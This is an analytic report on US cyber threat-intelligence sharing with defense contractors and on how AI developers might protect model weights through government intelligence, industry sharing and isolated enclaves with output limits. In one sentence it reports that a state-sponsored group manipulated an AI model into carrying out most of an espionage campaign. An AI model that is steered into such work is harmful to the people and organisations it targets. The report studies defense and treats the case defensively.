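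Machines can easily use the information that remains, but people have trouble interpreting it. The sonar company in the earlier example could make sense of a match in its April records because the note gave the months when the intruder had used the address. If the radar company received only a domain, it would not know whether a match from two years ago mattered, whether the domain belonged to spies or ordinary criminals, or that its industry was the target.

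The same domain might also come from a victim. Suppose another radar company finds it on a server and reports it to DCISE. The analysts there remove the company's name before telling anyone else, but they may have to remove more. Under the rule, identifying information includes details such as a program description or a facility's location if, taken together, they can be traced to the company. If only two companies make a particular radar, the analysts may have to leave out the radar as well, even though mentioning it would have prompted the radar's other suppliers to look for the domain.

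DCISE's analysts can make up for some of this by comparing members' reports with "all-source" intelligence, meaning intelligence of every kind. They may recognize the domain in the victim's report as the one NSA intercepted. The report may also make the domain easier to release, because it gives the government an unclassified explanation for how it knows about the domain.

DCISE then puts the domain into a report or a list of indicators, marks it with handling restrictions, and sends it to members, mainly through a website called DIBNet. The Department of Defense estimates that its analysts spend about two hours on each product. Members can download documents and data files, or connect their own software to DIBNet to collect new information automatically. A company with connected software can start looking for the domain soon after its release, but a small company may take days if an employee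 has to read a PDF and copy the domain into the firewall by hand.

Two hours of an analyst's time is probably a small part of the total delay. The victim has to notice the intruder, which can take months, and may then take up to 72 hours to report. Intelligence agencies need time to decide what they can release. Moving data between systems with different security levels is also difficult, and Kajal Pal, DC3's head of data architecture, called this his current challenge (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon's DC3 Building Data Mesh Fabric to Manage Growing Cyber Data*). The rule sets a deadline for contractors to report but none for the government to warn other contractors.

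The radar company's sensors then find a match. If the intruder has reached covered defense information, the company must report it to the Pentagon within 72 hours. If the company's filter merely stopped an email containing the domain, reporting is optional but still useful, because DCISE learns that the group is active and may learn another of its domains. DCISE can then repeat the process with the new domain.

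Members do not have to search, or to reply if they find nothing. If DCISE sends the domain to 1,300 companies and five report a match, it does not know how many of the other 1,295 looked. The five matches show that the group has targeted at least five members, but the lack of replies from the rest is weak evidence that it has not targeted them.

### What only cleared companies can receive

Some threat information is available only in classified form. To receive it electronically, a member must still meet conditions much like the old ones for joining: a facility clearance at the Secret level or above, approved means of protecting Secret material, an account for handling government encryption equipment and keys, and access to the Pentagon's secure voice and data systems. In 2016 the Department of Defense estimated that setting up electronic reception would cost about $4,500 for companies that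 at that time already had to hold a clearance. For a company without a clearance, getting one is a bigger obstacle than the cost, because it must have classified defense work or be bidding for some.

The department says classified reports mainly add context. In the radar example, cleared staff might learn which group was involved and that it was seeking radar designs, and then decide to hunt on the design servers first. But they could not load a still-classified domain into the sensors on the company's ordinary network, which is not allowed to hold classified information. Even a cleared company therefore depends on the government to release an unclassified version before it can automate detection there.

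Most companies that the 2024 rule made eligible have no access to this context. A commenter suggested that information for uncleared companies come with an "impact statement" explaining why the government was sending it. The department replied by describing its existing rules for marking and protecting information, and did not commit to adding an impact statement.

### What DCISE sends and the services it runs

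DCISE produces several kinds of report because an analyst planning next year's defenses needs different information than a firewall does. The report names below come from DC3.

| Product | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Threat Activity Report | Analysis of a particular APT group, campaign or piece of malicious software |
| Cyber Targeting Analysis Report | Analysis of a technology, platform or system that intruders are targeting |
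| CRF Rollup and Supplement | Indicators, context and TTPs that enrich contractors' mandatory and voluntary reports |
| Alerts, warnings, advisories and TIPPERs | Quick notice of serious vulnerabilities and current threats |
| Threat Information Product | Indicators from several sources, which may be CUI |
| Weekly Indicator Roundup | A regular collection of indicators that software can load automatically |

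The first two are mostly useful for the risk assessments and hunts that SP 800-172 requires, while the weekly roundup suits automatic detection. An indicator that appears only in the roundup may be several days old when members get it, which makes it less useful if the intruder changes domains every few days. Kalka told Host that 95 percent of DCISE's threat data is not found in commercial sources.

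DCISE also runs some defenses for its members. Its DCISE³ service examines the traffic passing through a company's firewall, scores it for risk, sends alerts and, if the company wishes, blocks malicious connections. The service can check this traffic directly against DCISE's own threat intelligence. This avoids several of the delays in the radar example, because the company does not have to download the domain, load it and report a match. Another service, DC3 ENSITE, combines threat intelligence with machine-learning detection and shows the results on a central dashboard.

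A company that finds a suspicious file can send it to DC3 through a secure website, which returns a quick automated analysis. This can help a small contractor without a malware analyst. DC3 also invites vetted outside researchers to look for weaknesses in contractors' public-facing systems. Companies do not need to belong to the DIB CS Program to receive this testing, according to DC3's *DIB Support and Resources*. The testing helps close some weaknesses that an intruder might use, but it does not show whether any have already been exploited.

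Members can also talk to government analysts directly. The department holds quarterly meetings and arranges exchanges between its analysts and those of the companies, and DCISE runs a 24-hour telephone hotline. In conversation, analysts can provide some of the detail that written reports leave out. For instance, an analyst may be able to tell a company which of ten indicators to look for first, but not why.

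### NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

NSA provides services to contractors through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. They are open to any company with a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or with access to the Pentagon's non-public information, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. This is a wider group than the DIB CS Program admits, and it would include the office-chair supplier. The Pentagon's chief information officer pays for the services, an NSA official told ClearanceJobs, so they are free to contractors. To enroll, a company applies online, confirms that it is eligible and signs an agreement.

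The best-known service, protective DNS, filters domain lookups. Before a computer can connect to a domain, it normally has to look up the numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. A company that uses the service sends its lookups through a filter, which withholds the address if the domain is on a list of malicious ones. The list combines commercial threat data with indicators that NSA has derived from intercepted communications, its own analysis and its partners.

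The filter lets a company benefit from NSA's indicators without receiving the list, so NSA has less need to worry about how each company would store it or who would see it. But the company learns little about the intruder from a blocked lookup. Its hunters still have to find out which program made the lookup and whether the intruder has another route that the filter does not cover. For example, the intruder's software may already contain a numerical address, which it can connect to without a lookup.

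NSA also receives data on contractors' lookups from the service and analyzes it for signs of how states are targeting the defense industry. NSA says the service handles 70 million lookups a day and has blocked billions of malicious ones. An earlier pilot with DC3 handled over 4 billion lookups in six months, or about 22 million a day, and blocked millions of connections. Unlike the voluntary reports, the lookup data reaches the government even when the company has noticed nothing. If NSA identifies a hostile domain in June, it could search its records from April and find companies that looked up the domain before anyone knew to block it.

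The blocked lookups include much ordinary crime, such as ransomware, as well as state activity, so their number is a poor measure of how the service performs against the most capable intruders. An expert quoted in Security Magazine's *NSA and CISA release cybersecurity information on protective DNS* warned that the service can miss "bespoke attacks which leverage domains lacking bad reputations". Companies therefore still need to detect intruders who get around it.

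Two other NSA services look for weaknesses. Attack surface management inventories the company's internet-facing systems and scans them for vulnerabilities. The company receives a list of problems to fix, which takes into account how serious each one is and whether attackers are already exploiting it. Information about exploitation comes from watching attackers, and it can change the order of repairs considerably. A moderate flaw that a state group is using this week may deserve attention before a severe one that nobody has exploited.

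Continuous autonomous penetration testing starts inside the network. Software imitates an intruder and tries to move from one machine to another, which shows the company how far a real intruder might get after stealing a password. The test does not require NSA to know who will attack, and its results help defend against many different intruders.

The remaining service, threat intelligence collaboration, gives companies non-public NSA intelligence about threats to the defense industry and lets them discuss it with NSA. The center's chief, Kristina Walter, has said that industry is as important as other government agencies to NSA's understanding of the threat. A company can check an NSA report against its own records and tell NSA what it found, and NSA can compare the findings of many companies. This works best with companies that keep good records and have analysts who can search them. A small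 contractor without such staff will probably get more from the DNS filter, which doesn't require anyone to read reports.

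## Four views on the intelligence support AI developers need

The Pentagon and NSA built their services for companies that hold defense information. An AI developer mainly wants to protect its model weights, and specialists disagree about how much help it needs from intelligence agencies. Some want the agencies to look for threats to developers and warn them directly. Others would rely mostly on the developers' own monitoring and on sharing among companies. Still others would rely mostly on designs that withstand intruders nobody has identified, and some worry about the downsides of close ties with intelligence agencies. Few people hold just one of these views.

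### Direct support from government

A state that wants a developer's weights may prepare for years before it touches the developer's network. It might assemble a team, study the staff, buy the same equipment the developer uses and look for flaws in it, and compromise a supplier. None of this appears in the developer's logs, but another state's intelligence service may see part of it, for example by reading the team's messages. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the US government may know more than developers about foreign espionage, while developers may see more of other things.

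The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has published the most direct request, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In it, Sella Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposes that US intelligence agencies set up dedicated collection, analysis and sharing of intelligence on state threats to AI systems. The agencies would report regularly, and urgently when necessary, on threats of theft, alteration or sabotage. Key employees of AI companies would get security clearances faster so that they could read classified reports.

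Collecting intelligence on a subject goes further than sharing what agencies already have. If no analyst covers AI developers, an intercepted message that names a data-center technician may mean nothing to the person who reads it. Mitch and colleagues therefore recommend that the government review how threats to AI developers rank in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what US agencies collect and analyze.

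IFP also gives an economic reason for public help. A company bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its models. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company also puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security while its competitors do not.

RAND claimed more cautiously in 2024 that carrying out every SL5 measure "will likely require assistance from the national security community". It did not say that this assistance should be intelligence, and it left government action outside the scope of its report. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly concluded that some measures against highly capable states might require government support and years of preparation.

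The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group that wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, is most concerned about vetting employees. A private employer can interview an applicant's references, but it usually cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached the applicant. The task force leaves open whether private vetting is enough or whether developers will need classified contracts, information sharing with government or new legal powers.

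For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would most improve AI security. Sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports among developers, the rest of industry and government ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues include government sharing of classified intelligence among the priorities because, they argue, developers face state threats that no single company can handle. Three of them work for Irregular, which tests AI developers' security, and they disclose that several recommendations could bring it business, though intelligence sharing is not among their examples. But Sella Nevo also co-wrote this paper, so its support for intelligence sharing is not fully independent of RAND's and IFP's.

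At least one developer has asked for such help. In a March 2025 letter to the White House, which Mitch and colleagues quote, Anthropic called for "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies" and for faster clearances for people in the industry.

How the intelligence should reach developers is a separate problem. A cleared employee can receive more detail, but only in a secure room, and he can pass little of it on to colleagues. The alternative is a "tearline", a version of a report from which the agency has removed anything that would reveal its source. Mitch and colleagues describe how this might work for a phishing campaign against AI developers:

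1. An intelligence agency writes a tearline and gives it to a single lead agency, which sends it to the developers' security teams.
2. Each team searches its systems and reports back, even if it finds nothing.
3. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and returns the result to the intelligence agencies.
4. Developers that found traces of the campaign receive further details.

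The Pentagon's program does not require negative reports, but asking AI developers for them is more practical because there are only a handful of leading ones. The single lead agency is a response to interviewees' complaints that too many agencies contact companies. Mitch and colleagues think CISA or NSA might suit intelligence work better than the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which others have suggested.

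They also distinguish three levels of information. Tactical information, such as a hostile address, helps a security team detect an intruder now. Operational information describes a campaign and its methods. Strategic information includes which states want the weights and how hard they are trying to get them. One industry expert told them that government sends too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. On this view, the most useful thing an agency could tell a developer might be that a particular state has made obtaining the developer's weights a top priority, even if the agency has no indicators to share.

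Agencies can also use intelligence on a developer's behalf without handing it over. Some government "red teams", which test an organization by attacking it, use classified reports to imitate foreign states' methods. CISA's team once spent eight months testing a federal agency in this way, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. IFP wants NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to carry out test attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, using physical break-ins and software flaws that are not publicly known. The developer would learn which of its defenses fail, though perhaps not which state uses the method.

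Some of these ideas are now US government proposals. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is a body through which companies, usually from one industry, exchange information about threats. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the center was still being planned and that the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office would set it up. The administration also proposed prioritizing intelligence on AI-related risks and sharing more threat information with developers.

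The center in the plan is meant to share AI security information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". That could mean warning a power company about a flaw in a model it uses, or about malicious software written with AI. The center could do this well without ever telling an AI developer that a foreign state is trying to steal its model weights.

### Monitoring and sharing by the developers themselves

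Most break-ins happen on private networks, so companies hold much of the evidence. AI developers also see something that no agency normally sees, which is what people do with their models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. Anthropic's own monitoring discovered this, as CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) points out. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank.)

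Developers are also in the best position to notice adversarial distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a competing model on the answers. The signs, unusual query patterns and groups of accounts that appear to work together, are in the developer's own records. Other developers can look for the same signs as soon as they hear of them.

In both cases the hostile party was, or would be, a user of the developer's product. Someone who breaks into the network to copy the weights does not have to use the model at all, so a developer's success against hostile users is only weak evidence of how well it would detect such an intruder.

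The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, runs the main channel for sharing information among leading developers. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. Its executive director described the approach to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). He declined to advocate specific policy measures, but said policymakers should prioritize making sure that existing channels can handle information about advanced AI before they create new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. Another of his priorities was that the channels carry a small amount of actionable information rather than a large volume.

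Speed is a big part of the case for sharing among companies. Suppose one developer discovers that a fake recruiter is sending its engineers coding tests that contain malicious software. The recruiter has probably written to engineers at the other five companies too, and the developer can warn them the same afternoon without waiting for anyone to decide what to declassify. Mitch and colleagues add that companies may be more willing to admit an incident to a few trusted peers than to the federal government, and that warnings within a small group are more likely to be relevant.

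They also cite a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey of companies that use threat intelligence. Only 17 percent of respondents called industry sharing groups their primary source, and 15 to 18 percent named a government program. The survey covered organizations in general, long before the current concern about AI developers, but it gives a reason not to expect too much from either industry groups or government programs.

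Industry-led sharing still needs legal protection from the government. Before the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a company that reported a weakness risked antitrust scrutiny and shareholder lawsuits. The act removed many of these risks, but Congress let it lapse for more than six weeks in the fall of 2025, and in February 2026 extended it only through September. CNAS wants Congress to renew it and state explicitly that it covers signs of distillation, since companies are unsure which AI-related information it protects. (One of the article's three authors runs an organization for sharing threat intelligence.) Meserole likewise asks for clear guidance on what developers may tell each other under antitrust and export control law.

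Leaving government out of intelligence sharing also has risks. In May 2000, a financial industry group learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus went on to reach an estimated 10 percent of all internet-connected devices. CNAS cites this case to argue for sharing with government, but it also shows that companies sometimes learn of threats first.

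### Protection that works against unknown intruders

Both kinds of sharing help a developer only if somebody has noticed the attacker. The SL5 Task Force and RAND do not reject intelligence, but they put much of their effort into measures meant to keep the weights safe even if no warning comes.

NIST's approach is similar in this respect. Ross and colleagues present SP 800-172 as a strategy with three mutually reinforcing parts: an architecture that is hard to penetrate, operations that limit damage (including threat intelligence and hunting), and systems that can survive an attack. A contractor that relied on intelligence and hunting alone would be using only part of the strategy.

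RAND's benchmark for SL5 goes much further. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and strict rules prevent even authorized staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Eight independent layers of security protect the weights, because a leading state probably knows of software flaws that the public will not discover for years. A developer cannot tell which layer such a state can already defeat, so each layer needs others behind it. Some of RAND's experts also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

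The task force's design is similar. Computers that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside an isolated network and run only software that the developer has tested and approved. Data travelling between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a state with a backdoor into one would still have to break the other. A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave should prevent theft "even if other security measures fail".

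This limit is useful because the weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets at most 1 megabyte per second out. An intruder who controls every computer in the enclave would still need about 23 days to copy them. He would be using the entire connection, and people would notice that the model had stopped answering. If he used only a tenth of the capacity to stay hidden, he would need about 230 days. Compressing the weights would shorten these times, but the limit works the same way whoever the intruder is.

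Output limits protect the weights less well when a service is popular. If a million people each receive 200 bytes of text per second, the limit must allow 200 megabytes per second, which is enough to steal the weights in under three hours. The developer could divide the service among many enclaves with a low limit on each, but it would then have more copies of the weights to protect. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. One of the main cases the task force has in mind is a developer whose models mostly do research inside the company, which would probably need to send out much less data.

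Isolation has other drawbacks. Transfers above the limit have to use encrypted physical media, and the task force admits that this may rule out training one model across several sites. Mitch and colleagues also support limits on outgoing data, but note that no agreed standard for them exists and recommend pilot projects. Current best practice at leading AI developers still falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

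Even complete isolation would reduce a developer's need for outside information without removing it. Training data would still have to come in from outside, and the task force considers existing methods of screening it inadequate against sophisticated adversaries. A state may have compromised the developer's equipment suppliers, and some people must have access to the rooms. Intelligence about a particular supplier or employee could therefore be very valuable.

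### The costs of close ties with intelligence agencies

Most people who describe these drawbacks want to limit them but still favor some form of sharing. Senator Rand Paul is an exception. According to CNAS, which disagrees with him, he has blocked long-term renewal of the 2015 act and tried to remove its protection against lawsuits.

Privacy was the main objection when Congress passed the act, because critics thought it let companies give the government too broad a range of information. CNAS believes that a decade of practice has largely settled this concern. It may return in a more serious form for AI developers, because their records include what customers write to a model. A developer that reports a suspicious user might have to decide how many of that user's conversations to include, and whether to include those of other users who only resemble him.

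Companies also worry about how an agency will use what it learns. Mitch and colleagues expect that some developers would hesitate to let government red teams into their networks. The tests might interrupt work, reveal trade secrets or conflict with promises to protect customers' data, and any weaknesses the teams found might lead to more government scrutiny. As a first step, Mitch and colleagues suggest tests in which the government's and developer's teams work together openly, within limits agreed beforehand.

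The problem is harder when one agency has several roles. CAISI evaluates developers' models for national security risks, and would also help set up the AI-ISAC. A developer that reported a break-in through CAISI would be informing the body that tests its products. If it reported to the Pentagon instead, it might be informing a customer. The 2015 act exempts information shared under it from public records requests, and prevents agencies from using it against the companies that shared it in regulatory proceedings. But the act probably does little to ease defense contractors' familiar worry that a customer will hold a break-in against them. Meserole asks the government to clarify when it might have to disclose sensitive information that companies provide voluntarily.

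Secrecy also creates difficulties inside the company. In the Pentagon's program, only US citizens may see the information members receive. If AI developers got intelligence on the same terms, a foreign engineer who runs the network could not read a warning about it, and the company would have to give the job to someone else or act on the warning without its best expert. Requiring clearances would further reduce the number of employees who could read the intelligence.

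Developers outside the United States might get no intelligence support. IFP's proposal is for American industry, and the SL5 Task Force says its mission is to help US developers. A European company with equally valuable model weights would have to turn to its own government, which may know less or have no program for sharing intelligence.

Mitch and colleagues warn that a security team with more information than it can process may overlook the item that matters. They also note that companies have made little use of some earlier government sharing platforms. A poor intelligence program could therefore leave a developer slightly worse off than if it had none.

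### Where the views fit together and where they part

A developer could largely follow all four views. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state has found a way into a model of network switch. It sends a tearline to six developers, and one of them finds the switch in its network, along with signs of an intruder. That developer tells the other five how the intruder behaved, which the agency did not know. Meanwhile, the developer's limit on outgoing data has kept the intruder from taking more than a small part of the weights. The developer also reports to the agency without waiting for its lawyers, because the two agreed in advance on what the agency may do with such reports.

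Isolation also makes monitoring easier, because an enclave has so few legitimate connections that any new one stands out, whereas an unfamiliar connection on an ordinary office network is one of thousands. An enclave's designers can also use intelligence to decide which suppliers to avoid.

But a developer has limited money, skilled staff and management time, so it has to decide what to rely on most. That choice depends largely on three factual questions.

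The case for direct government support is strongest if agencies regularly discover intrusions on their own that victims have missed. If agencies learn about most break-ins from victims or security companies, developers could get much of the same information directly from those sources.

The information that government can share might not expose a top-tier state operation. An agency may know a great deal about a state's hackers in general but have nothing that matches an operation built for one developer, or nothing it can release without losing its source. In that case, the developer would do better to spend its next dollar on isolation, at least against the most capable states.

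AI developers can use threat intelligence only if they are eligible for the programs that distribute it and the staff who need it are allowed to read it. The terms also matter, because a developer might reasonably refuse the intelligence if the only way to get it were to give an agency broad access to its systems and customer records.

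## Does government know of intrusions that victims miss?

A government agency can learn of an intrusion before the victim does if it reads the intruder's messages, seizes a server the intruder has rented, or finds the intruder in one network and recognizes the same traces in another. But agencies also learn much from victims and security companies. Agencies rarely publish how they learned of an intrusion, and most of the evidence that they know of intrusions before victims do is indirect.

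### Who tells the victim

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins and publishes yearly figures on how its clients learned of them. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), organizations noticed the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of the cases it investigated in 2025. An outside organization told them in 34 percent, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14 percent. In 2024, they noticed it themselves in 43 percent of cases, and an outside organization told them in another 43 percent.

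An outside organization may be the FBI, a security company, a supplier or a customer, so the 34 percent is an upper limit on the share of victims that first heard from a government agency. The true share is probably well below it. Even when the FBI notifies a victim, it may be passing on something another victim reported.

Most of these cases are not state espionage. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, and financially motivated groups made up 41 percent. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, which slightly lowers the share of victims that outside organizations alerted. Without the ransomware cases, which were about 13 percent of the investigations, that share rises from 34 to about 37 percent.

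The time that intrusions go unnoticed is more informative about spies. The median in 2025 was 14 days for all intrusions but 122 days for espionage. Across all intrusions, the median was nine days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them. Outsiders' median may be longer because they find intrusions that victims had already failed to notice, not because they are slow.

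The longest stays involved BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a network at will. Intruders install it on equipment such as remote-access devices, which cannot run the usual monitoring software. It went undetected for 393 days on average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that these devices have little storage, so investigators find few traces on them. Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days, so if they discover such an intruder on day 393, they have no logs from the first 303 days.

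An outsider might well see what this victim cannot, for instance by watching the server the hidden program connects to. But without the old records, the victim could not confirm a warning or work out what the intruder took.

Mandiant's sample is also limited to organizations that called in the firm, usually because somebody had noticed something. It would therefore leave out the cases that matter most here, such as an intrusion that an agency watched but kept quiet about to protect its source, or one that nobody has found.

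### Three state intrusions and an early warning

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the SVR used the code to get further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The SVR had been inside SolarWinds' own network since 2019.

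FireEye, a private company that then owned Mandiant, uncovered the operation in December 2020. It noticed that someone had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account without the employee's knowledge. FireEye's investigators traced the intrusion to Orion and published their findings. The US government formally blamed the SVR four months later.

According to a 2023 article in *Wired*, Justice Department staff had already noticed in May 2020 that a server with a trial copy of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar system. The department brought in Mandiant and asked SolarWinds for help, but nobody worked out the cause. If an intelligence agency had known that the unfamiliar system belonged to the SVR and had told the department, the operation might have ended half a year sooner.

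General Paul Nakasone, then the head of NSA, told senators in March 2021 that the government misses some intrusions partly because foreign hackers rent servers inside the United States, where NSA's legal authority to monitor is very limited. An intruder who wants model weights from an American data center can also rent servers in the country.

The 2023 theft of government email has the best official record. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, investigated it and reported in 2024 that a group linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let it forge proof of login to other people's mailboxes. The group read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations.

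The State Department's security operations center noticed the intrusion on June 15, 2023, when a detection rule its staff had written flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log of opened messages, which Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers with a more expensive license. The department told Microsoft the next day. The Board criticized Microsoft for failing to notice the loss of the key.

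A government body detected the intrusion first in this case, but only as a Microsoft customer. Public accounts include no earlier warning from an intelligence agency, and a private company with the same log and rule could also have caught the intruder. The case is therefore stronger evidence for the value of good monitoring than for the value of intelligence sharing.

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into telephone and internet companies. By the end of 2024 the White House counted nine American victims. The Cyber Safety Review Board had started a review, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 before they could finish. What the public knows about the order of events therefore depends on what officials and companies have chosen to say.

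Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said that month that her agency's threat hunters had found the same intruders on federal networks before anyone connected them to the telecom break-ins. That discovery, together with tips from industry, led law enforcement to servers the intruders had rented, whose contents helped reveal the wider campaign. T-Mobile said it had noticed and cut off an attempted intrusion into its own network that came through another carrier's connection.

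| Case | Who noticed | What gave it away | Known role of government intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | FireEye, a victim | An unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account | None before discovery; attribution afterwards |
| Microsoft-hosted email, 2023 | State Department, a victim | A log of opened messages and a rule written by its staff | None before discovery |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | CISA on federal networks; companies also contributed | Threat hunting, then the intruders' rented servers | Helped to uncover the wider campaign |

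Of the three cases, only Salt Typhoon shows the government giving companies information they lacked. Even in that case, by Easterly's account, CISA found the clue by searching the government's own networks and did not at first understand what it was part of.

These cases are a skewed sample, though, because when an agency learns of an intrusion by secret means and privately warns the victim, both have reasons not to talk about it. The national security officials who told RAND that most highly resourced state attacks never become public may have had such cases in mind.

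One became public because of its political consequences. In September 2015 an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to warn it of Russian hackers in its network. The technician who answered was not sure the caller really worked for the FBI, and he found nothing when he looked. The committee did not bring in a security company until the spring of 2016. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had been inside the same Russian group's network since 2014 and had passed what it saw to the Americans.

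Governments sometimes know of an intrusion before the victim does, by means that no company has. The committee lost about seven months because the warning was hard to verify and contained too little to search for. A single example cannot show how often agencies have such knowledge.

### Unique data and useful data

DCISE claims that 95 percent of its threat data is not found in commercial sources, which seems relevant to whether government knows of intrusions that victims miss. The summary of Host's article gives the figure as "up to 95 percent". *DC3 and the DIB*, Kalka's slides from early 2024, had put it at 80 percent.

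Neither source explains how DCISE measured it. The slides list the 80 percent under DCISE³, the service that compares contractors' firewall logs with threat feeds from the defense industry, government and commercial suppliers. The figure may come from that comparison. The result would depend on which commercial feeds DCISE had bought, whether DCISE counted an indicator as shared if a vendor published it a month later, and whether "up to" refers to the best month or the best category of data. The rise from 80 to 95 percent could reflect better data or a different comparison.

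Threat intelligence feeds also normally overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020), the first independent measurement of what leading commercial vendors sell, compared the indicators of two such vendors, whose customers can pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The project's summary, *Commercial threat intelligence*, reports that only 4 percent of the indicators overlapped for intruder groups that both vendors tracked, and at most 13 percent overlapped across all their data. Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* adds that each vendor overlapped by less than 1 percent with any of the free feeds in the comparison.

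Studies with other designs also found little overlap. In a comparison of 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes, published in 2019, a few feeds had a lot in common but most did not. This was true in both periods studied, which were two years apart. An analysis presented in August 2025 put the overlap among providers at 1 to 5 percent, depending on how strictly one defines a match. Either vendor in the 2020 comparison could probably have advertised that more than 90 percent of its data on the same groups was unique. DCISE's 95 percent is about what one would expect from any source that collects its own data.

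A method that biologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many indicators exist in total from such small overlaps. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 indicators for one group, and 40 appear on both lists. The second vendor's list then contains 4 percent of the first vendor's. If each vendor found its indicators independently and by chance, this suggests that the second list also contains about 4 percent of all the group's indicators that could be found. The total would be 1,000 × 1,000 / 40, or 25,000.

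The assumption of independence is certainly wrong to some extent. Vendors have customers in different countries and industries, so they see different attacks, which makes the estimate too high. False positives, harmless addresses or files that a feed lists by mistake, also inflate it, because two vendors seldom make the same mistake. Still, a customer of either vendor should not assume it gets most of what is known about the group, let alone most of what exists.

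By the same reasoning, if 5 percent of DCISE's indicators also appear in commercial feeds, that figure gives a rough idea of how much the commercial feeds cover. Estimating DCISE's own coverage would require the share of commercial indicators that DCISE also has, but DCISE has not published it.

Uniqueness also doesn't show where the data came from. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DCISE Fact Sheet* (2023) describes DCISE as drawing on contractors' reports as well as government sources. A domain that a radar company reported would count as unique if no commercial vendor had it, even though the victim discovered it and the government only passed it on. The domain would still be valuable to other contractors, but an industry group could have passed it on too.

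An indicator can also be unique but useless. If DCISE sent out 1,000 random internet addresses, nearly all would be missing from commercial feeds, and none would help anyone. A domain that appears in every commercial feed on Friday is still very useful to a company that received it from DCISE on Monday. Kalka told Host that members sometimes hear of threats before they become public, which may be a better argument for the program than the 95 percent figure.

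The program's usefulness could be measured by the intrusions members found because of it, but DCISE publishes other counts. Kalka's *Enabling Cyber Action* reports that in the 2024 fiscal year DCISE issued 1,600 reports and other products, 44,000 indicators, 46 alerts and 133 quick notices called TIPPERs. DCISE³ was analyzing logs from more than 350 firewalls and blocking 46,000 threats a month, or roughly 130 per firewall. Most were probably automated scans, which reach every firewall on the internet.

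The earlier slides are more relevant because they mention that DCISE³ allowed DCISE to warn partners about SolarWinds compromises. They do not give the number of partners or the date of the warnings. The date matters because anyone could search for the same traces after December 13, 2020.

### What auditors found at CISA

CISA runs a larger and more open exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). Any organization that accepts the terms can receive indicators automatically and free of charge, and can submit its own. AIS is better documented publicly than DCISE because Congress ordered regular reviews of it. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG).

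| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Two contributors account for most of the swings. Sharing collapsed in 2022 when a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 after a private cybersecurity platform joined in March and began passing on its customers' contributions. The platform supplied 89 percent of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the collection for federal agencies.

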